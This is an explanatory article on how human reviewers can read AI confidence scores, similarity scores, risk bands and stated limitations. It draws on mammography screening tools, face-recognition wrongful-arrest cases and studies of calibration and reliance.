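# What a Human Reviewer Must Know to Read AI Confidence Scores, Uncertainty Signals and Stated Limitations

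## The reviewer's task and the signals on the screen

Many AI systems pass their output to a person, who decides whether it takes effect. To help with the decision, they attach signals such as a percentage, a colour, a hedge in words or a page of known weaknesses. Hospitals, public offices and companies use this arrangement as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The safeguard depends on the person reading the signals correctly, which takes some knowledge that a good doctor or caseworker may never have had reason to acquire.

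Breast screening gives a concrete case. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, describe how radiologists at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore do this with Transpara, a commercial program that gives each examination a score from 1 to 98 and marks the spots that look suspicious. Suppose an examination comes up with a score of 80 and the label "elevated". It would be natural to take this for an 80% chance of cancer, and quite wrong. The vendor puts every score from 75 up in the elevated band and expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations there, or about one in six. (For the intermediate band, 43 to 74, it expects 4 per 1,000.)

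The radiologist can accept the program's flag and recall the woman for more tests, or reject it and return her to routine screening. The radiologist can also check further before deciding, for example by looking at last year's images or asking a colleague. In any field, a reviewer is a person who must choose whether to accept an AI output, reject it or check it further before it takes effect.

Oversight includes more than the reviewer's work. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce the risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Some people correct or override single outputs in real time, while developers watch for trends over many cases and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. A reviewer works in the real-time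 layer, with one case on the screen. One case cannot show how reliable the system is in general, or how often outputs with similar scores are correct, so the reviewer has to get that information elsewhere.

### The signals and how systems produce them

A class probability is a percentage for each answer the system can give. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "85% chance of diabetes". A typical neural network first computes a raw number for every possible answer. A function called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total, so that the final numbers are positive and add up to 1. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for three diseases become 67%, 24% and 9%. This calculation doesn't show how often the system is right when it reports 67%. Calibration is the agreement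 between the reported probability and how often the system is right, and someone has to measure it separately.

Developers can extract a similar number from a language model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had a model sort parliamentary questions into topics. The score was the highest probability of any valid topic code at one chosen position in the output. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that position could fall before the final answer, so the score was not necessarily the probability of the label the model finally gave. Yorke also states explicitly that the score was not a calibrated probability of being correct.

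With a risk band, the reviewer sees a word or a colour: "high risk", in red. Someone has chosen cut-off scores and the software sorts cases by them. What "high" amounts to varies enormously, even within breast screening:

- The maker of a program called MammoScreen, in its own guide to the score (MammoScreen (2025)), reports about one cancer in nine examinations in the red band, which runs from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale.
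- ProFound AI, the product in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, puts a woman in its high category from a 1.6% risk of a diagnosis within two years.
- In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, the investigators defined high risk as the top tenth of scores from a model called Mirai, because that was a number of women the clinic expected to be able to handle. They estimated about 60 cancers per 1,000 in this group.

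A top-tenth band is really a rank. Some women would be in it even if hardly anyone in the population had cancer.

A similarity score measures how alike two items are. For example, a passport photograph and a still from a camera might receive a score of 92. Face-comparison systems commonly turn each face into a long list of numbers and compute how close the two lists are. AWS's *CompareFaces*, the reference page for a face-comparison service from Amazon's cloud division, describes the score as an indication of how closely the faces match. By default, the service returns only faces that score 80 or more. A score of 92 does not mean there is a 92% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The service also returns a number called "confidence", which concerns only whether the box drawn on the picture contains a face.

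Some systems return a set of possible answers. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, compare three outputs for the same imaginary patient: "disease B"; "disease B, with probability 75%"; and "B or D", at a confidence level of 95%. The set comes from conformal prediction, which usually needs past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model. The software computes how well the true answer fits each of these cases and finds the cut-off that about 95% of the true answers meet. For a new patient, it keeps every disease that meets the same cut-off. Over many patients, the set will contain the right disease about 95% of the time, provided the new patients are the same sort of patients as the old ones. Because the 95% is an overall rate, the sets for some unusual group of patients can contain the right disease less often.

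According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a set with several answers signals uncertainty, a set with one answer signals confidence, and an empty set marks a case too unusual to fit any class. A set such as "B or D" is useful to the doctor because it suggests ordering the test that separates B from D.

When the output is a quantity, the system can give an interval instead of a set. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a forecast of 943 crimes in a city, plus or minus 10. Developers can obtain an interval by conformal prediction, or by making many predictions for the same case and measuring their spread. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) names two common ways to produce those many predictions. One is deep ensembles, in which developers train several networks separately, and the other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network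 repeatedly with random parts of it switched off.

A wide interval can have more than one cause, and the reviewer's best response depends on the cause. Bhatt and colleagues point out that if the input is noisy, as with an unreliable blood test, more training data will not help, though a better test might. If the training data held few cases like this one, the uncertainty comes from the model, and the reviewer has reason to give its output less weight.

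An unfamiliar-input warning is a message such as "this image differs from those used in training". A system can produce one by measuring how far the new input lies from the training examples and raising an alert beyond some distance. The warning has to be separate from the confidence score because softmax always divides 100% among the answers the system knows, however strange the input. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Given a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model confidently labelled the object a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learnt. Unfamiliar-input warnings are rarer than a reviewer might assume. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical-imaging models that compare new images with stored examples, found only four studies out of 101 that explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. If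 no warning appears, the system may not have been built to give one.

Language models can also express uncertainty in words, as in "this clause is probably unenforceable, but I am not certain". *U-Lens* (2026) counts hedges, statements of confidence and explanations of what may be unreliable as such signals. By default, a language model generates a hedge word by word, like the rest of its answer, so "probably" may not reflect any separate measurement. A designer can also compute a score first and then display it in words. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) looks at chatbot indicators presented as percentages, category labels and ordinary sentences. A reviewer may be unable to tell from a sentence on the screen whether it is based on a score.

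The last signal is the limitation statement, a document or notice in which a provider sets out where a system is untested, weak or not meant for use. AWS's *Comparing faces in images* includes a short one, which recommends that a human review the result before anyone acts on it if the decision affects a person's rights, privacy or access to services. Such a statement covers the system as a whole, so the reviewer has to notice when it applies to a particular case. Suppose the woman whose mammogram scored 80 has a metal clip in her breast from an earlier biopsy. Ambinder and colleagues note that vendors derive their expected cancer rates largely from groups without such clips or past surgery, and that the rates may not carry over. The screen still shows 80, but the radiologist can no longer assume that the chance of cancer is one in six.

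### Failing in either direction

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may distrust a program and still accept its output because the queue is long.

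| | Reviewer accepts the flag | Reviewer rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The woman has cancer** | Correct reliance: further tests can find it | Under-reliance: the cancer goes undetected for now |
| **The woman has no cancer** | Over-reliance: needless tests and worry | Correct rejection: she returns to routine screening |

The table has no column for checking further because a reviewer who does so eventually makes one of the other two choices. Checking takes time, though, so a reviewer who checks every case at length saves no time by having the system.

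These definitions count outcomes, so a radiologist who recalls six women with elevated scores and finds one cancer has, by the table, over-relied five times, even though all six decisions may have been sensible given what was on the screen. Because one case is weak evidence about a reviewer, researchers measure reliance over many cases. Some also use a stricter procedure, in which people answer first on their own, then see the AI's advice and answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice. Cases where the first answer already matches the advice cannot be classified this way, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

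Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability from case to case. ("Calibrated" here describes a person's trust rather than the system's scores.) Even a well-chosen fixed level of trust is not enough. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten, and a reviewer who knows this accepts everything. The reviewer is also right nine times in ten and never under-relies, but all of the system's errors get through, as they would without a reviewer. To do better, the reviewer needs a way to tell which cases the system is likely to have got wrong, and the signals are meant to provide it.

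### Three kinds of competence

Reviewers need three kinds of knowledge to read the signals, and people often confuse them. Statistical knowledge is knowing what a type of number means in any context, such as that 167 per 1,000 is about one in six, or that a 95% set will miss the right answer for about one patient in twenty. Knowledge of the particular system includes what its score means, where its bands begin and who its makers tested it on. Knowledge of the subject matter lets a radiologist recognize a bright spot on the image as a surgical clip.

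None of them can replace the others. A statistics professor who had never come across Transpara could not work out from a score of 80 that the chance of cancer is about one in six rather than 80%, because that figure is in the vendor's guide. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may not have read the guide. An engineer who knows the guide by heart cannot tell whether the shadow next to the clip is a scar or a tumour.

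Organisations tend to hire for subject knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as typically either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts trained in how AI systems fail. Gaube and colleagues argue that the job increasingly requires overseers to understand how models behave and what kinds of errors they make, too. Reading a system's scores well is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the authority to override it, and Langer and colleagues list the power to intervene among the conditions for effective oversight, along with knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

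The split between these competences also explains how a reviewer can misread a correct signal. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. Better software can help a good deal with the first two, but interpretation also depends on what the reviewer already believes and how serious a mistake seems. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool that shows 95% intervals around its estimates of how far a breast cancer has advanced. If the intervals for many healthy patients extend into early-stage cancer, doctors may decide that the tool is too vague to be useful and override it every time. This would be under-reliance even if the intervals were accurate.

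Labels can also lead a reviewer to mistake one score for another. ProFound AI gives two scores for one mammogram, both on a scale from 0 to 100. One is confidence that the image shows a cancer now, and the other is the risk of a diagnosis within two years. A Java sample in AWS's documentation prints that a face "matches with" a certain percentage "confidence", but the percentage is the service's confidence that the box contains a face. AWS returns the similarity score in a separate field, which the sample never prints. A reviewer whose software copied this code could see an accurate 99.9% beside a poor match, because the number means only that the picture almost certainly contains a face.

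## What event a score refers to

Before using a score, a reviewer must be able to say in a full sentence what it measures. For a probability, that sentence gives roughly what share of a certain kind of case will have a particular outcome, as in "Of 1,000 examinations in the elevated band, the vendor expects 167 to show cancer." "The system is 80% sure" is incomplete because it leaves out both the cases and the outcome. Statisticians call the group of cases the reference class. People often leave it out, and the omission is easy to miss because each listener assumes one without saying so.

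### Thirty per cent of what?

The best-known evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) questioned 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked each person to pick the best and worst of three readings of the forecast "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow": that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the last, that when the weather looks as it does today, at least a trace of rain follows the next day in three cases out of ten.

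About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct reading. Only a third to a fifth did in the four European cities, where the most common choice was "30% of the time". The Europeans also picked the correct reading as the worst of the three more often than either of the others. When people answered in their own words, several said that three meteorologists in ten believed it would rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

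Most of these people restated the percentage correctly, for example as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. But they disagreed about what it referred to. This changes the forecast considerably, because anyone who chooses "time" or "region" believes it is certain to rain somewhere tomorrow.

Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still chose a wrong interpretation of them. People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to answer correctly (r = 0.2). These results are some reason to doubt that reviewers will learn what a score means just by seeing it every day.

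The figures depend on how the researchers worded the options. In an earlier American study, which Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, only 3% of respondents chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. A majority made a subtler mistake, taking the forecast as the chance of rain somewhere in the area rather than at any given point. Misreading a rain forecast also has little practical effect, since people with different readings would take an umbrella at nearly the same probability, between 51% and 56% on average.

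Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist had never checked how they understood the figure, and nothing in the conversation had exposed the difference. The remedy was to tell patients that out of every ten people who take the drug, three to five have a sexual problem.

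### From two photographs to one number

The probability in a rain forecast has a correct reference class, even if many people get it wrong. A similarity score in face recognition is harder to interpret because it has no reference class, although it is often shown with a percent sign.

Police start with a "probe", a picture of the person they want to identify. The *Facial Recognition Primer* from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, explains that the software first detects the face and then turns it into a list of numbers, called a template or feature vector. The list often has several hundred entries, and in modern systems a neural network produces it. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people, adjusting it until the lists from two photographs of the same person are closer together than the lists from photographs of different people. A single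 entry usually doesn't measure anything recognisable, such as the width of the nose.

One common way to compute the closeness of two templates is to scale each list of numbers to a length of 1, multiply the lists entry by entry, and add up the results. Identical templates give 1, and the lowest possible value is −1. For example, the toy templates (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) give 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Companies might display this same similarity between two faces as different scores. One might show it as 96. Another might stretch the range from −1 to 1 over a scale from 0 to 100 and show 98, or over a scale from 0 to 1,000 and show 980.

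This calculation uses only the two photographs. The chance that they show the same person also depends on how many other people would have scored as high against the same probe, and on whether the person the police want is in the database. So "93% match" means something like "these two templates have a closeness of 93 on this product's scale". To get a probability, someone would have to collect many searches with known answers, take those in which a candidate scored about 93, and count how often that candidate was the right person. That proportion might be 93%, but it could also be much lower, such as 9%.

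The operator affects the score too. In an affidavit about face recognition searches, Clare Garvie, who has written extensively on police use of the technology, warned that results can vary widely with the choices made at each step.

### Ten strangers

How closely two photographs match can be very different from the probability that they show the same person. Suppose a police database holds one photograph each of 1,000,000 people, and the software lists everyone who scores above a threshold. If the false-match rate at that threshold is 1 in 100,000, about one in every 100,000 comparisons between photographs of different people will score above it, so a search of the whole database would list about 10 wrong people.

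But a single search makes a million comparisons, and a million divided by 100,000 is 10, so about ten strangers will appear on the list whether or not the culprit is enrolled. (Ten is an average; if the comparisons are independent, most searches will produce between 4 and 16.) If the culprit isn't enrolled, every candidate is wrong. If the culprit is enrolled and scores above the threshold, the list has 11 names, and a candidate drawn at random is right one time in 11, or about 9%. The investigator can't tell from the list whether the culprit is on it. If the culprit is on the list in only half of all searches, a random candidate is right less than 5% of the time.

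Searching a larger database for a single culprit produces more false matches. FACES, a search system that police across Florida use, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a court filing from a civil-liberties group. At the example's rate of 1 in 100,000, which is assumed for the arithmetic, one search of that many images would produce about 385 false matches. A real rate depends on the algorithm, the threshold and the photographs, and could be far lower. Even at 1 in 10 million, a search of FACES would produce about four false matches.

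Some systems return results without applying a threshold. The British Parliament's research office, POST, describes a police search that lists the most similar images from a national database of over 16.5 million facial records. Such a list always has a top result, even when the right person isn't in the database.

A face search usually doesn't produce a lead either. A review from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that 81 of 4,006 searches by Scottish police, about 2%, gave a positive match or lead. The other searches didn't all fail because the culprit wasn't enrolled, since a blurred probe image or a cautious operator can also end a search. Still, an officer has poor grounds for assuming that the right face is normally on the list.

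A higher score is stronger evidence of a match. Suppose that at a threshold of 93 the false-match rate falls to 1 in a million. The search now returns about one stranger instead of ten, and if the culprit still clears the threshold, a random pick is right about half the time, up from 9%. This improvement comes from the lower false-match rate, which somebody must measure on photographs like the probe because it can't be worked out from the figure 93. The stricter threshold will also exclude some culprits, particularly when the probe is poor. If the culprit was never enrolled, the one remaining candidate is the stranger who looks most like him.

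A higher-scoring candidate in a list is generally more likely to be the true match than a lower-scoring one, so choosing the top name should work better than choosing at random. Testing is again needed to measure how much better, and the ACLU of Florida points out that a true match can appear far down the list. Combining the strength of a match with the chance that the culprit was enrolled requires Bayes' rule, which belongs with the discussion of base rates.

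### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In November 2023 a man tried to get a girl under twelve to leave with him from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The investigation led to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon sued in June 2026, and most of what follows comes from his complaint, which gives only his side.

An officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's camera footage. The face in the pictures was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office put these pictures, or others of similar quality, into FACES. The sergeant emailed the result to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach, who noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers also believe that the email left out the number and scores of the other candidates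 the search returned.

The investigator had several reasons to doubt the result. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras in the county had not recorded either of his vehicles on the day of the incident or the day before or after. The investigator included the 93% score in the application for an arrest warrant but, according to the complaint and the ACLU's later *First Amended Complaint* (2026), left out these reasons for doubt. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

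The application also cited a photo line-up, in which the manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The ACLU of Florida argues that the line-up mostly repeated the FACES match and was not independent evidence. FACES had picked Dillon from millions of images because his face resembled the one in the footage, and the police then chose five other photographs for their resemblance to Dillon. A witness who remembered the real culprit well would therefore tend to pick Dillon, whether or not he was guilty. An investigator who knows that the score of 93 measures resemblance can see that a line-up, which also tests resemblance, adds little. An investigator who reads the score as a 93% chance of guilt will probably think the line-up has confirmed the case.

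By the same complaint's count, more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States involved such a line-up. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because the number of correct searches and arrests is missing.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES and is one of the defendants, rejects the blame. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office says that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'", that officers must investigate independently, and that the arrest reflects "a people problem". It maintains that only an officer who wrongly found probable cause (the legal ground for an arrest) can be liable. It also points to an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system. But if the complaint is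 accurate, the Jacksonville Beach investigator didn't run the search; he read a number in an email from another agency. A training rule for people who operate the software may never reach the people who act on its output.

### A Kentucky ruling and a British inspection

Alain Vizcay Osorio's case raises the same problem with a shorter list. Police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in 2024. According to a newsletter's account of the lawsuit, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the search returned two men, Osorio from an old booking photograph and someone else from a Facebook profile. At least one had to be the wrong man, so the output itself showed that this search could return a false result. The detective settled on Osorio, who went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that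 he had not been at the bank.

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that at this stage he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued. Meredith saw "good reason" to think the detective would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully described how he identified Osorio. The ruling doesn't decide who is right, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

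Neither lawsuit establishes what the officers believed the result meant, but a British inspection comes closer. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), in which police search with an image after an incident. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In police usage, intelligence is information that suggests where to look next. The inspectors also found that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results.

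"Some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority, so the finding shows that the misunderstanding exists but not how common it is. The inspectors also found that users uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, and that an algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Both problems matter for the count of strangers, because a single false-match rate for everyone can hide a higher rate for a particular suspect's group or for pictures of the quality the police have.

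Even critics of face recognition can describe its output misleadingly. In Bot Mutiny's summary, a campaigner from the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch objects that officers treat face recognition as evidence rather than as "a probability score", but the output isn't a probability score either.

### A failure to read or a failure to investigate?

Pinellas's defence has considerable support. Jacksonville Beach already had a written order that FACES results were "strictly investigative leads", and the Florence police had a similar policy. An officer could follow either one without knowing what a similarity score is. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another wrongful arrest in the Jacksonville area as one of a string of cases linked to faulty use of the technology and "a lack of investigative rigor". Even if 93% had been a true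 probability, about one such suspect in 14 would have been innocent, and comparing Dillon's scar with the footage would have been worthwhile.

I think the two explanations are less separate than this defence makes them sound, because how an investigator reads a number affects what they do next.

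## Calibration and discrimination, and whether people notice a miscalibrated system

A reviewer who knows what event a score refers to can still go wrong, because the score may be inaccurate. Suppose a city council uses a program to sort letters by department, and the percentage beside each answer is, according to the manual, the probability that the department is correct. If only 60 of every 100 answers marked 80% are correct, a clerk who reads the score as the manual intends will accept too many wrong ones.

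Statisticians assess a score on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. In a medical example from *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of the patients with a predicted probability of 30% have the event. A program is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

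Discrimination is how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are. A program that showed 52% beside every right answer and 51% beside every wrong one would discriminate perfectly, even though both scores suggest roughly even odds. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, calls it essential to assess both discrimination and calibration.

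The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the share of outputs that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. A perfectly calibrated program has an error of zero.

Analysts measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they lower a threshold from the top of the score scale to the bottom and, at each step, plot the share of right outputs above the threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score separates right outputs from wrong ones no better than chance, and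 an AUC of 1 means it separates them completely.

The AUC in a product's documentation may measure how well the product separates two kinds of cases, not how well its confidence scores separate its right answers from its mistakes, as Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*. For a mammography program, AUC is usually the chance that a woman with cancer gets a higher score than a woman without it.

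### Two tools and 1,000 letters

Suppose two tools, A and B, sort the same 1,000 letters, and each gets 700 right. Tool A shows 70% confidence beside every answer. Tool B shows 95% beside each of its 700 right answers and 85% beside each of its 300 wrong ones.

Tool A is perfectly calibrated because all its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%. But it has no discrimination, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5.

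Tool B's answers fall into two bins. In the 95% bin every answer is right, so the gap is 5 points. In the 85% bin every answer is wrong, so the gap is 85 points. Weighted by the size of the bins, the calibration error is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 85 = 29 points, which is terrible. Yet the AUC is 1, since every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. (The 29 depends on the bins. An analyst who put everything from 80% to 100% into a single bin would compare an average confidence of 92% with an accuracy of 70% and report an error of 22 points.)

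Suppose the clerk has time to check 300 letters. With Tool A, the clerk has to pick them at random and will find about 90 of the 300 mistakes. With Tool B, a clerk who knows that the mistakes are the letters marked 85% can check those and find all 300. A clerk who doesn't know this will probably read 85% as a good score and accept every mistake, perhaps more readily than with Tool A's 70%.

Tool B is also easier to repair. Its developer could relabel 95% as 100% and 85% as 0%, but no relabelling could help Tool A, which has only one label. Real scores are messier, but developers can often fix them in a similar way, for example with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Li and Steyvers note that improving discrimination typically requires changes to a model's design or training.

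The same two researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, tested how much discrimination matters to people. They had 110 participants watch moving dots of four colours and decide which colour was most numerous. In each trial, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. The AI had four versions, each right 66% of the time, that differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. Participants' final accuracy was 67% with an AUC of 0.50, 69% with 0.76, 73% with 0.89 and 78% with 0.99.

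A fifth version was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants on their own, but had an AUC of 0.99. People who worked with it also reached 78%, well above those who had a more accurate AI with poor discrimination. They could take its advice when its confidence was high and keep their own answer when it was low. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the best point to switch is the confidence score at which the AI's observed accuracy equals the person's own. For any clerk using Tool B, that score is between 85% and 95%.

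This advantage disappears if the reviewer can only guess. Such a reviewer should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is better.

A buyer who hears about only one of the two properties will often hear about discrimination. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (2019) cites systematic reviews that found medical researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. It also warns that a model with good discrimination can still overestimate every patient's risk. A reviewer can trust such a model to rank patients by risk, but shouldn't present its estimate of 20% to a patient as their actual risk.

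### Right on average and wrong for a subgroup

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. If a system routes a letter with a confidence score of 80%, the letter goes to either the right department or the wrong one, so nobody can check the score against that one result. A system can also be calibrated for one group of letters but not for another.

Suppose a third program shows 80% beside all 1,000 letters. It correctly sorts 680 of the 800 typed letters, or 85%, and 120 of the 200 handwritten ones, or 60%. Altogether it gets 800 right, so its overall calibration error is zero. But it is overconfident by 20 points on the handwritten letters, and a clerk who handles only those can't tell this from the overall figure.

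Calibration within many subgroups at once is called multicalibration. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where the subgroups might be defined by sex or ethnicity. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) apply it to subgroups defined by how confident the human decision maker already is. Among letters marked 80%, for example, the program might be right 95% of the time when the clerk had the same department in mind and 50% of the time when the clerk had favoured another, so 80% is too low in the first case and too high in the second. They show that multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence is enough to let a rational person make the best possible decisions from the program's confidence and their own.

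Adjusting an AI's scores in this way improved people's decisions in one study, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played an online card game with the AI's help. To do the same at work, an organisation would need to record how confident its reviewers were before they saw the output, but few reviewers are asked this.

Researchers sometimes use "calibrated" for single outputs, which can confuse readers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with scripted advice that was right half the time and labeled as high, medium or low confidence. They called a piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. By this rule, a perfectly calibrated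 weather forecaster would be "miscalibrated" every time a day with a 90% forecast of rain stayed dry. The rule is closer to a case-by-case version of discrimination.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label pointed the right way, but by only 2 points where it pointed the wrong way. So people followed the label in both cases. However, everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and part of the difference may come from which puzzles got which label.

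Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated advice with misleading labels as slightly less useful (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). This is weak evidence. The ratings depended much more on whether the label said high confidence (2.48 on average) or low (1.87).

### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people directly whether an AI's confidence matched its accuracy. In two online experiments with 126 participants each, people decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer.

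The AI was a script that got 70% of the photographs right for everyone. Its confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below these averages. Statisticians call agreement between the average prediction and the overall rate calibration-in-the-large, a term used in the guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. The Singapore researchers deliberately varied only this kind of calibration.

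In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning any correct answers. The researchers then explained what overconfident, underconfident and well calibrated mean, and asked which of the three described the AI. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) chose correctly, as did 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%). Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group, so the results show no sign that anyone noticed the miscalibration.

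Participants could hardly have noticed the miscalibration. Without the correct answers, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working alone on these photographs were right about 65% of the time. Even with the correct answers, ten photographs are far too few to distinguish an AI with 70% accuracy from one with 80%, because the first gets seven right on average and the second gets eight. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need about 140 photographs with known answers to have a good chance of telling the two apart.

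The miscalibration affected decisions anyway. Participants then saw 30 more photographs, again without feedback. The table gives the results of both experiments. In the second experiment, participants had extra help during practice.

| Average stated confidence (AI 70% accurate) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a wrong AI answer:** no help / help | 30% / 32% | 28% / 29% | 41% / 32% |
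| **Did not switch to a right AI answer:** no help / help | 83% / 80% | 73% / 73% | 73% / 80% |
| **Gain in accuracy, in points:** no help / help | 6.5 / 7.0 | 11.9 / 12.5 | 7.2 / 8.0 |

Without help, overconfidence increased over-reliance and underconfidence increased under-reliance. When the AI's confidence was off by ten points in either direction, participants lost roughly 40% of the benefit they got from a calibrated AI. The figures for not switching look very high because they appear to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI, so the differences between groups are more informative than the figures themselves.

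Before practising, participants in the second experiment read a notice that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. They also saw whether their answer was correct after each practice photograph, and learned the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Afterwards, 74% of those with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one described it correctly. About a quarter of each group still got it wrong, even though they had read the answer in the notice.

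Knowing about the problem didn't lead to better decisions. People warned about the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without the warning. With the underconfident AI, under-reliance stayed about as high as before. The warning seems to have lowered trust in the answers as well as in the scores. Average trust in the overconfident AI's answers was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 without the warning, although the AI was right just as often.

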